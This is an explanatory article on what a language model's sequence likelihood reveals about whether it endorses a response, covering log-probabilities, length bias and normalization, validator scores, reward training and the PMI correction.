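# What a language model's sequence likelihood does and does not reveal about its endorsement

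## What sequence likelihood is and what endorsement would mean

A language model is a program that takes a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It writes a response by repeatedly picking a piece, adding it to the passage and predicting again. The probability of a whole response, called its sequence likelihood, is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each piece in turn. Researchers use this number to grade models on multiple-choice tests, rank candidate answers and estimate how confident a model is. A high likelihood may also be a sign that the model regards the response as correct or good. How reliable a sign it is depends on how much of the number comes from the response's content, rather than from its length, its wording and the way software cuts it into pieces.

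### From tokens to a log-probability

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and suppose that the tokenizer, the software that does the cutting, splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra". Suppose also that the model gives "Can" a probability of 0.7 as the first token, and gives "berra" a probability of 0.9 once "Can" is in place. The probability of the two together is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. This is the chain rule of probability. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁ to yₘ, with the upright bar meaning "given", it reads

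P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

A product of hundreds of such factors is tiny, so researchers usually work with its natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Since ln 0.7 is −0.357 and ln 0.9 is −0.105, the log-probability of "Canberra" is −0.462 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A log-probability of zero means certainty, and a response is about 2.7 times less likely for each nat below zero. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the mean log-probability, here −0.231, which OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) lists as another common way to choose among responses.

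A language model can score a response it did not write, such as a student's essay, another model's code or a deliberate mistake. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how a widely used testing program calculates the score. The program joins the prompt and the response, drops the final token and runs the model once. Because the model makes predictions at every position in parallel, that single run gives probabilities for the possible tokens at each position in the response, given everything before it. The program looks up the probability of each token that the response actually contains and adds the logarithms of these probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, it scores each option and counts the one with the highest log-probability as the model's answer.

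The sum covers only the tokens supplied, so unless the scorer also includes the end-of-response marker, 0.63 is the probability that the model's answer begins with "Canberra", which differs slightly from the probability that "Canberra" is the whole answer. The score also depends on the exact prompt. When Biderman and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions under two common prompt styles, its accuracy was 50% with one and 72% with the other.

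Getting access to a model's log-probabilities can be harder than computing them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, can score any text. For example, vLLM, a program for running such models, has a setting that returns log-probabilities for the tokens of the prompt, so a user can include the response to be scored in the prompt.

The companies that serve the strongest models offer much less. OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes an option to return log-probabilities for the messages that the model itself writes. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to stop requesting log-probabilities from the GPT-6 family unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer that lets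 OpenAI's software work with Claude models ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the field empty. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Google's cloud service. About a year later, a reply on Google's forum to a developer's post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* (J_Kvt), said that models in the 3.x series no longer return them, by design. Outside researchers who want to score text of their own choosing are therefore largely confined to open-weight models.

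A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so the probability of its final answer is conditional on that particular working. To get the answer's probability given the question alone, one would have to average over all the working the model might have produced.

### Three claims a high likelihood might support

If a response has a high likelihood score, someone might conclude that the model tends to produce it, that the model judges it correct or good, or that it actually is correct or good. The table extends the Australian example with invented numbers. The fourth column gives the probability that the model answers "Yes" rather than "No" when shown the response and asked whether it is correct.

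| Response | Probability | Log-probability | P(Yes) | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.63 | −0.46 | 0.97 | yes |
| Sydney | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.10 | no |
| It is Canberra, founded in 1913 as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. | 0.0003 | −8.0 | 0.95 | yes |

The first claim is nearly true by definition, since a sampler that draws tokens from the model's own probabilities will produce "Sydney" about one time in five. But the claim is about a specific string of words. The model will almost never write the long sentence in the third row, even though it gives Canberra as the answer, in some wording, most of the time.

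This model gives "Sydney" about 600 times the probability of the long sentence, although when asked, it rejects "Sydney" and accepts the sentence. The sentence has a low probability because it has many tokens and because the same thing could be said in many other ways. A weaker model might also answer "Yes" to "Sydney" because it has learned a common misconception. It would then both produce the wrong answer and judge it correct, and its judgment would not be evidence that the answer is true.

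Some of this separation follows from arithmetic. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt must add up to 1, so a higher probability for one good response leaves less for the rest, whereas any number of responses can be judged correct. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to name a noble gas. There are seven right answers, and an ideal judge would accept each with a probability near 1. No model could give all seven a high probability of being its answer, and nobody would expect it to answer "oganesson" as often as "helium".

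### Endorsement as an answer to a question

Here endorsement means the model's judgment that a response is correct or good, given when someone shows it the response and asks. Rodriguez and colleagues use the model in these two roles. As a generator it receives a prompt that asks for an answer, and the log-probability of a response under that prompt is its generator score. As a validator it receives the question together with a response and has to say whether the response is correct. They add up the probabilities of several spellings of "Yes" and of "No", and take the logarithm of the ratio between the totals:

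validator log-odds = log [P(Yes) / P(No)].

A positive value means the model is more likely to accept the response than reject it, and zero means the two are equally likely. In the table, "Canberra" gets about +3.5, the long sentence +2.9 and "Sydney" −2.2.

The verdict is also a next-token probability from the same model, but it deserves a separate name because the model is predicting something different. The validator always outputs one short word, whether the response under review is a single name or a page of code, so length and unusual phrasing cannot lower the score merely by adding factors to a product. They can still affect the verdict, as they can affect a human grader, but only through the model's reading of the response.

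This remains a working definition. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the validator's probability as the model's current "belief", in quotation marks, but they caution that language models have no internally consistent belief about the answers to a problem, and that even if they had one, these prompts would not necessarily bring it out. A differently worded question may produce a different verdict. The definition is still useful because anyone with access to the probabilities can measure it, and because the validator's prompt, unlike the generator's, includes a direct question about correctness. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that most of the probability falls on "Yes" and "No" when the prompt calls for one of them, so the models at least follow the instruction.

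### What training builds into the number

Developers usually train a language model in stages, and each stage changes what the likelihood reflects. The first stage produces a base model, which learns only to predict text. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that comes next in a huge collection of documents more probable. Nothing at this stage marks a sentence as true or false. If people who discuss the Australian capital often mistakenly write "Sydney", a good predictor gives "Sydney" a probability that matches how often they write it. Instruction tuning then trains the model in a similar way on a smaller collection of prompts, paired with responses that the developers want it to imitate.

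Reward training works differently. The model produces responses of its own, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high scorers more probable. The reward may come from a second model fitted to people's preferences, or from an automatic check such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Without a restraint the model can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood when reward training began. Training then seeks the highest average value of

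r(x, y) − β × [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)],

where the average runs over the responses that the new model itself produces. Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π(y | x) is the probability that the new model assigns to that response, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model assigns to it, and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective, π*, has an exact form:

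π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses. It makes the new probabilities add up to 1 and is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the new probability is proportional to the reference probability times exp(r/β). Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective shows why this is the optimum. The objective becomes β log Z(x), which training cannot change, minus β times the average of log π(y | x) − log π*(y | x). That average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. It is never negative and equals zero only when they agree, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

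With a large β the new model stays close to the reference model, and with a small β the reward dominates. Suppose the model in the table is the reference model, right answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and β is 0.5. The probability of every right answer relative to every wrong one then rises by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4. "Canberra" goes from about 3 times as probable as "Sydney" to about 23 times. The long sentence gains the same factor, but "Sydney" was about 600 times as probable and is still about 80 times as probable. The ratio between the two right answers does not change. So even a reward that is always correct leaves much of the old ordering in place. Actual training only approximates the optimum, and the reward reflects the judgment of the person or system that did the scoring, which need not match the verdict the model gives when asked.

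### Calibration, correlation and AUROC

A single response can show that likelihood and judgment may differ, but it takes many responses to find out how often they do. The same is true of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its success rate. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and no single case can establish this. OpenAI asked GPT-4o whether a short biography of Ada Lovelace contained enough information to answer two questions that it covered only in part. The model answered "False" to one with 99.14% probability and "True" to the other with 99.59%, and OpenAI commented that such figures measure certainty, not correctness. Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence helps tell good answers from bad, since a model that is right 60% of the time can achieve it by attaching 60% confidence to every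 answer.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 (one falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relationship) to +1. A within-prompt correlation compares different responses to the same question. A within-dataset correlation is calculated across the questions in a benchmark, so it may partly reflect that easy questions get both confident and correct answers. The within-dataset correlation can be high even when the within-prompt correlation is near zero.

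AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The table contains two pairs of a correct and an incorrect response. Log-probability ranks "Canberra" above "Sydney" but ranks the long sentence, which is also correct, below "Sydney", so its AUROC is 50%. The validator's verdict ranks both correct answers above "Sydney", for an AUROC of 100%.

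Real cases can look worse than the invented one. Rodriguez and colleagues took an instruction to turn a sentence about a pair of boots into an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. They had the open-weight model Gemma-2-9b-it score a set of emails as responses to it, none of which the model had written. The generator score had an AUROC of 43%, so an email that broke the instruction outscored one that followed it more often than not. Its correlation with the validator log-odds was −0.24. These figures come from one prompt chosen as an illustration and are not an average. Rodriguez and colleagues explain the result partly by the fact that the high-scoring failures were short, generic and close to the wording of the prompt.

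## How length moves the number, and what normalization repairs

The log-probability of a response is a sum of negative numbers, one for each token, so every added token lowers it. Even a token to which the model gives a probability of 0.99 lowers it by about 0.01 nats. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, point out that the reduction is never exactly zero, because the model gives every token in the vocabulary some probability.

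Suppose a model scores two answers to the same question. One has 5 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, and the other has 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8. The total log-probabilities are 5 × ln 0.6 ≈ −2.6 nats and 40 × ln 0.8 ≈ −8.9 nats, so the short answer is nearly 600 times as probable, even though each of its tokens is less probable. Dividing by length reverses the order, giving means of −0.51 nats per token for the short answer and −0.22 for the long one. An answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a higher total than the short answer only if it has 11 tokens or fewer.

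Neither ranking involves a judgment about what the answers say. Exponentiating the mean log-probability gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.6 and 0.8. Researchers still use this figure as a standard correction for length. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces facts from training data to a model's answers, uses it to measure how strongly a model favors an answer.

### The empty translation

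Researchers ran into length bias in machine translation before today's chatbots existed. Translation programs usually look for a likely output with beam search, which builds translations token by token and keeps only a fixed number of the best partial ones at each step. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) reports that widening the beam of a Russian–English system from 10 to 1,000 partial translations made its output worse, even though keeping more of them should help. The system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 24.9 to 3.7, and 37.3% of the outputs at the wider setting contained no words.

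A year later Stahlberg and Byrne found the single most probable output for each of 2,169 English sentences that a model was to translate into German. Exhaustive search is normally impractical, but because every token lowers the total, the program can drop a partial translation once it scores below the best complete one found so far. For 51.8% of the sentences, including almost all of those longer than 40 tokens, the most probable output was the empty translation, in which the model ends its output immediately. The exact search scored 2.1 BLEU, against 30.3 for a beam of 10, so beam search had worked well largely because it failed to find the most probable output. A stronger model did better, but the empty translation was still the most probable output for 25.8% of sentences.

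Murray and Chiang explain how a decent model can score an empty translation above a correct one. The empty translation's score depends only on the probability of stopping at the first step, and a full translation has to stay above that score to its end. In their example, the empty translation scores −10.1, and the correct translation falls below that by the third token. To prevent this, the model would have to make stopping at the first step less probable than the whole correct translation, before generating any of it.

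The most probable string can still be very improbable. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) repeats the exact search for the most probable string with a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that completes short stories. The empty ending was the most probable one for 28.7% of 1,571 stories, although its probability averaged 4 or 5 in 10,000. Sampling from the model would almost never leave a story unfinished. Every other ending to those stories is even less probable, because a great many endings share the remaining probability.

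When the search covered only endings of one fixed length, the most probable ones were good. Stahlberg and Byrne had seen the same in translation. On the shorter sentences they could test, the most probable output of the same length as the human translation scored 37.9 BLEU, slightly above the 37.0 of beam search. These results suggest that likelihood is much more informative between candidates of equal length, though not necessarily reliable. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) extends the search to a larger model, LLaMA-7B, and finds that its most probable outputs have other defects besides emptiness, and that the most probable output is more likely to be empty when the prompt is open-ended.

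### Length penalties and what they decide

Engineers had been patching the score for some time. According to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), the company's translation team first divided the log-probability by the length, then by the length raised to a power between 0 and 1, and finally by

lp(y) = (5 + |y|)^α / (5 + 1)^α,

where |y| is the number of tokens and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 the divisor is 1 and nothing changes. Murray and Chiang tested plain division against a simpler correction, a fixed reward γ added for every token, and got similar results from the two. Applied to the two invented answers, the corrections disagree.

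| Score | 5 tokens at 0.6 | 40 tokens at 0.8 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −2.6 | −8.9 | short |
| Mean | −0.51 | −0.22 | long |
| Google's penalty, α = 0.2 | −2.3 | −6.0 | short |
| Reward of 0.5 per token | −0.05 | +11.1 | long |

The winner changes at an α of about 0.83 with Google's formula and at a γ of about 0.18 with the per-token reward. The model's probabilities stay the same, so the developer's choice of setting determines which answer wins. Developers base that choice on criteria outside the model. Google's team tuned α for BLEU and chose 0.2, alongside a second term that rewards covering the whole source sentence. Murray and Chiang raised γ when the outputs were shorter than the human translations and lowered it when they were longer. Their tuned values ranged from 0.35 to 1.2, depending on the languages and beam width.

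The corrections improved translations. Murray and Chiang's reward raised the Russian–English system's score with the beam of 1,000 from 3.7 to 25.7 BLEU. But Stahlberg and Byrne found that dividing by length raised exact search only to 36.4, below the 37.0 that beam search had reached without correction. They concluded that normalization produces translations of about the right length but doesn't fix the model's underlying fault. Training can reduce the need for a length penalty. After Google trained its model further on a reward for translation quality, the penalty made almost no difference. The team's explanation was that the model had already learned not to leave out parts of the source. Training that raises likelihood itself can instead shorten a model's outputs.

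### Why the mean over-corrects

Dividing by length is a fair correction only when all tokens are equally hard to predict. In practice, a few tokens account for most of the uncertainty, and the rest are easy to predict from them. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) gives the example of a model that sorts questions into topics such as "Business & Finance". Once the model has produced "Business &", the word "Finance" is nearly certain. Suppose the three tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.99, and the one-token label "Health" has a probability of 0.3. "Health" is more than three times as probable as the full business label, but length normalization ranks the business label higher because the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 0.45.

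Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that switching from totals to means barely changed average performance across eight classification datasets. The average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives each category equal weight, rose from 54.2 to 54.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and fell from 49.7 to 48.7 for Mistral 7B. Scores on some individual datasets changed more. For Llama, normalization added 8 points on one dataset with 150 categories and subtracted 3 on another. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), a study of models that answer multiple-choice questions about images, reports a similar trade-off. Normalization raised accuracy on questions where the shorter option was correct and lowered it where the longer one was, so overall accuracy either rose slightly or fell.

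*LBR* (2026), which studies language models that recommend items by writing out their names, traces the fault to treating all tokens as equally informative. Tokens with a probability close to 1, known in that field as "ghost tokens", add almost nothing to the total but still increase the token count it is divided by. If the 5-token answer above gained ten tokens that the model was certain of, its total would stay at −2.6 and its mean would rise from −0.51 to −0.17, above that of the 40-token answer. A response could raise its mean this way by repeating the question or ending with a stock phrase. Dividing by bytes of text instead of tokens removes a dependence on the tokenizer but doesn't solve this problem.

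In *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that the average log-probability of tokens rises over the course of a response, and also within each sentence as the distance from the last punctuation mark grows. They attribute both trends to context, since the more a model has already written, the fewer continuations make sense. Long responses and long sentences therefore have higher mean log-probabilities than short ones of the same quality. To correct for this, they multiply each token's probability by a factor that shrinks with its position in the response and its distance from the end of the previous sentence, and they cap the result so that near-certain tokens cannot dominate.

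This effect matters when developers select training data. To teach a model to reason, they often collect worked solutions from stronger models and keep those with the highest mean log-probability under the model they are about to train, on the theory that these suit it best. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested what this method selects in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*. Four reasoning models each wrote five solutions to 800 math problems, and an automatic checker screened the solutions so that they differed little in correctness. The small model Qwen3-4B-Base then scored all 20 solutions to each problem, and the method kept the top five. The chosen solutions had markedly longer reasoning steps, meaning more tokens per sentence.

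This happens mostly because of how steps begin. The first token of a step is hard to predict because it often sets the direction of the argument. Wang and colleagues give an example of an 8-token step that starts with "But again". Its first token has a log-probability of −6.69, and the whole step averages −2.15. A 67-token step with the same opening words starts at −5.48 and averages −0.41. The first token contributes −0.84 to the short step's average but only −0.08 to the long one's. It doesn't explain the whole difference, since the short step would still average −1.51 without it.

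Step length affected selection more than total length did. Longer solutions had higher means, as the position effect predicts, but the solutions the method kept averaged about 9,800 tokens, compared with 15,400 for the rest. One of the four source models wrote longer steps and got consistently higher means than the other three, so the method drew heavily on its solutions. Some of the apparent preference for long steps may therefore reflect other features of that model's writing.

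Wang and colleagues tried two repairs. One leaves the first token of every step out of the mean. The other uses a regression to estimate how much the share of first tokens lowers the mean, and then removes that effect. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the solutions each method selected and averaged its results on several math tests. The average score was 31.4 with the plain mean, 44.6 with first tokens left out, and 47.5 with the regression. On one of the tests, training on the solutions with the highest corrected scores gave 80.0%, compared with 77.4% for those with the lowest. So the likelihoods did contain something useful about the solutions, but sentence length obscured much of it in the uncorrected mean.

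### Regressing length out

In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how the total and the mean each depend on length and proposed a general correction. They treat low likelihood as a sign of uncertainty and rescale scores and lengths to run from 0 to 1. When Llama 3.1 8B translated from German to English, uncertainty based on the total rose with output length (slope 0.45), while uncertainty based on the mean fell (slope −0.08). The signs were the same for news summaries and math problems, so dividing by length reversed the bias without eliminating it.

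The correction starts from a set of outputs, each with an uncertainty score u and a length |y|. Through these points Vashurin and colleagues fit a straight line,

û = α|y| + β,

which gives the uncertainty to expect from an output of that length. The corrected score is the residual, u − û, or how much more uncertain the output is than others of its length. Take the two invented answers again, with the log-probability's sign flipped so that higher means more uncertain, and suppose the line is û = 0.25|y| + 1. The short answer scores 2.6 where the line predicts 2.25, so it is slightly more uncertain than usual. The long answer scores 8.9 where the line predicts 11, so it is clearly less uncertain than usual and now ranks first.

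Fitting this line requires no information about which outputs are correct. But on some tasks quality really does change with length, and the residual would discard that. For these tasks Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line to outputs with known quality,

q̂ = δ|y| + γ,

and use u − û − q̂ as the corrected score. If quality falls with length, subtracting q̂ makes long outputs more uncertain again, by an amount that matches the fall. About 500 labeled outputs are enough to fit it.

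They tested the method on eight translation datasets, one of news summaries (XSum) and one of grade-school math problems (GSM8K), using models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and seven measures of uncertainty. They scored each measure by how much the average quality of the remaining outputs improves as the most uncertain ones are discarded. Discarding at random scores 0, and discarding in perfect order of quality scores 1. For each dataset they compared the best uncorrected measure with the best corrected one. On translation, the corrected measure scored higher in 60 of 72 comparisons across three models and three quality measures. In one comparison for Llama 3.1 8B on German to English, the best score rose from 0.48 to 0.56 with correction. The same model's best score stayed at 0.37 on summaries and rose from 0.36 to 0.40 on math.

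Correcting the total for length helped with translation, by 0.09 to 0.18 on average, but had no effect on math. Correcting the mean helped with math by 0.09. Long math solutions were more often wrong, so the total was already right to give long outputs lower scores. The mean gave them higher scores, which is why correcting it helped.

The tests used one output per prompt, so they don't show whether the residual can pick the better of two answers to the same question, only whether it can identify which questions a model answered well. Judging which response a model endorses requires the first comparison. The user also has to know beforehand whether quality depends on length. Vashurin and colleagues assumed that it doesn't in translation, because automatic quality scores barely changed with length in their data. But automatic scores can have a length bias too. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found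 one in translation metrics that work without a human reference, and reduced it by training a metric to predict errors per unit of length instead of total errors.

### When the grader has the same bias

Grading errors would matter less if they were random. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) works out how these errors affect AUROC. If an automatic grader mislabels answers at random, every score looks less accurate than it is, but no method gains an unfair advantage. When the grader's mistakes depend on something that also affects the score, the result is biased, and a method can look good because it shares the grader's bias.

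Length can affect both the likelihood score and the grader. A common automatic grader, ROUGE-L, compares the words of an answer with those of a short reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and the model replies with the 13-word sentence from the earlier example, "It is Canberra, founded in 1913 as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne." The reply contains the whole reference, but only 1 of its 13 words matches, so its ROUGE-L F1 score is 0.14 out of 1. Several studies of uncertainty count an answer as correct only above 0.5, so they would mark this one wrong. The sentence also has a low total log-probability because it is long. The study would therefore conclude that likelihood had detected an error, although the answer is right.

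To find out how often this happens, Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven graders on four question-answering datasets and four models. They included length alone as a baseline. It was competitive with the uncertainty methods when graders scored answers by matching words or similarity of meaning, but it came last when another language model graded them. Four people also graded each of 450 answers, and the language-model graders agreed with them best. A version of ROUGE-L that measures only how much of the reference appears in the answer does not penalize length, but it would also accept a reply that lists both Sydney and Canberra.

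Earlier reports that likelihood detects mistakes therefore need checking against the grader they used, particularly if the score was a total and the grader counted matching words. Santilli and colleagues warn that using a language model as the judge can also inflate the result if the same model supplies the likelihood score, because its errors in the two roles can be correlated.

### When length is informative

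Removing the effect of length from a score is a mistake when length predicts the quality of an answer, as it sometimes does. In the math problems that Vashurin and colleagues studied, accuracy fell as solutions grew longer, probably because harder problems need more steps and each step is a chance to go wrong. In news summaries, quality rose slightly with length. When Wang and colleagues chose training examples by length alone, a model trained on the longest solutions scored 77.8% on a math test, compared with 73.2% for a random selection and 71.2% for the shortest.

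Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, provide the best evidence that length can compete with likelihood even under careful grading. They ranked 14 ways of detecting wrong answers, using several language-model judges so that the result would not depend on any one of them. Answer length ranked in the top three in 31% of their question-answering tests, compared with 12.5% for a score based on the mean log-probability and 37.5% for one based on the total. This need not contradict the last place that length took in the tests by Santilli and colleagues, because the two papers count differently, and a method can do badly on average and still be among the best on a third of datasets. When Ielanskyi and colleagues chose the grader most favorable to length, it reached the top three in 56% of tests.

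The direction of the effect depends on the task and on what is being compared, so no fixed penalty will be right everywhere. Across different questions, a long answer may signal a hard problem, and a score that penalizes it will often be right. Between two answers to the same question, the difficulty is the same, and the extra length may come from a mistake, a fuller explanation or a wordier style. In both cases, the information comes from counting tokens, which doesn't require the model's probabilities, and it is evidence about the answer rather than the model's opinion of it. Before treating a likelihood score as evidence of either, a study can report how well length alone does, as Santilli and colleagues did, and see how much the probabilities add.

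## How wording, fluency and common content move the number

Two responses of the same length can have very different likelihoods for reasons that have little to do with which is right. One may have a higher likelihood because it uses an everyday term where the other uses a technical one, or describes a common situation where the other describes a rare one. A response can also have a high likelihood because it is bland or repetitive.

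### Competition between wordings

Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of a question that asks what to call a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct, but a generator is more likely to produce the more common expression. Suppose a model gives "heart attack" a probability of 0.60, "myocardial infarction" 0.02 and "stroke", which is wrong, 0.06. Together, the two correct answers are about ten times as likely as "stroke". But if a multiple-choice test offers only "myocardial infarction" and "stroke", a program that picks the likelier option will choose "stroke", because it is three times as likely.

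Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. A surface form is one particular wording of an answer, and all possible wordings compete for the same total probability. When they asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, for the most populous nation in North America, it gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A." Noncommittal replies such as "I don't know" also compete, and often have a high probability.

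*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) proposes measuring the competition as the total probability of all unlisted wordings that mean the same as one of the options. Nobody can list every synonym, but competition can't have changed the model's choice if the total probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two. In the example, 0.92 lies outside the options and the gap is 0.04, so competition may well have decided the result. If the test had listed "heart attack" instead, 0.34 would lie outside and the gap would be 0.54, too large for competition to overturn. As the paper's title indicates, moving more probability onto the listed options doesn't always raise accuracy, so competition can't be the only reason models choose wrongly.

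Holtzman and colleagues tried to remove the competition on a dataset that asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. One item begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gave the first a higher probability, although bars usually close at a fixed hour. The researchers then reversed the sentence so that the model scored the same words, "the bar closed", after each possible cause. This time "it was 3 AM" scored higher. In the original version, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20 nats, which made the answer about 55 times less probable. In the reversed version, the same change left the log-probability at about −12.

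The results for the whole dataset are less clear. Reversing the sentences raised the accuracy of raw likelihood for four of the eight models, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. Accuracy for the largest version of GPT-3 fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. These figures only weakly support Holtzman and colleagues' conclusion that competition is the main reason raw likelihood does worse than their proposed correction. The researchers do point out that the reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit of reversing them.

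### Messages and mistakes

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general account of what goes into the likelihood of a text. It starts from how people produce the sentences that models learn from. A writer has a message in mind and puts it into words, either following the rules of grammar or making a mistake. The probability of a string of words s is then

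P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m),

where the sum runs over every possible message m and over the two values of g, which is 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if not. P(m) is how often people express the message, P(g | m) is how often they get its grammar right or wrong, and P(s | m, g) is how likely this string is to result. To keep the mathematics simple, Hu and colleagues count each choice of wording as a separate message, so that every message has exactly one grammatical form. On this account "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are two messages, and the first is much more common.

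Suppose writers express a message m with probability P(m), make a mistake with a small probability ε, and can make that mistake in K equally likely ways. The grammatical sentence then has a probability of about P(m), and a version with one particular mistake has a probability of about P(m) × ε/K. If ε is 0.01 and K is 10, the grammatical sentence is about 1,000 times as probable as each version with a mistake. But a common message with a mistake is still more probable than a grammatical sentence whose message is less than a thousandth as common.

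Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the eight strings that combine "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. On average, GPT-2 gave the grammatical strings higher probabilities than the other five. But it gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom write about several moons.

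The account leads to three predictions, which Hu and colleagues tested on about 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese, using base models from small versions of GPT-2 to Llama-3-70B. The first prediction concerns minimal pairs, in which a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence express the same message and differ by a single mistake. Their log-probabilities should rise and fall together, because a more common message makes both sentences more probable. The correlation was strong, and it generally weakened as the two sentences differed more in meaning.

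The second prediction is that the gap in log-probability within a pair should match the gap in how acceptable people find the two sentences. Hu and colleagues compared these gaps, using existing ratings by native speakers, and found a correlation in both English and Chinese. The correlation was weaker in English for pairs less alike in meaning, but this pattern was not clear in Chinese.

According to the third prediction, likelihood should separate unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences poorly, because their messages vary freely. Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences and tried raw log-probability and four adjusted versions of it. None had an AUROC above 75%. Within matched pairs, the grammatical sentence scored higher about 80% of the time. Both figures give the chance that a grammatical sentence outranks an ungrammatical one, so matching seems to help, but only moderately. The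 pairs in these datasets vary in how closely they match, which may have limited the gain.

No threshold of raw likelihood can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, although some critics argued that such a threshold would exist if a model had learned grammar. Sentences can be any length, so for every ungrammatical string there are infinitely many grammatical ones with a lower probability. Likelihood is informative when two strings share a message and differ in one respect. Researchers can arrange this for grammar by comparing a grammatical and an ungrammatical version of the same message.

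The effect of correctness is harder to isolate, because a true answer and a false one express different messages. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" are close in length, grammar and style, so their likelihoods differ mostly because of P(m). But P(m) reflects both what the model has learned about the world and how often people write each sentence, and comparing the likelihoods cannot separate these two influences.

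How common the content is affects a model's answers even when it should be irrelevant to the task. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, decoded messages written in a simple cipher. The cipher's rules fully determine the answer, but GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable sequence of words.

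### The PMI correction

If part of a response's likelihood comes from how common the response is everywhere, one remedy is to subtract the log-probability it has when the question is absent. The result is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, between the question x and the response y:

PMI(x, y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y).

The table applies it to the medical example, with invented probabilities for the answers when no question comes before them.

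| Answer | Probability with the question | Probability without it | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart attack | 0.60 | 0.003 | 200 | 5.3 |
| stroke | 0.06 | 0.002 | 30 | 3.4 |
| myocardial infarction | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 200 | 5.3 |

The two correct answers now tie, and both beat "stroke". To see why, let c be the concept that an answer expresses, and assume that each wording expresses only one concept. The probability of the answer is then the probability of the concept times the probability of choosing that wording for it:

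P(y | x) = P(c | x) × P(y | c, x) and P(y) = P(c) × P(y | c).

If the question doesn't influence which wording people choose, P(y | c, x) equals P(y | c). The two cancel, which leaves

PMI(x, y) = log P(c | x) − log P(c).

The correction therefore removes the effect of how common the concept is, as well as how common the wording is. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x)/P(y) equals P(x | y)/P(x), and P(x) is the same for every answer to a question. So PMI ranks answers by how probable each one makes the question, which is roughly what the experiment with reversed sentences measured directly.

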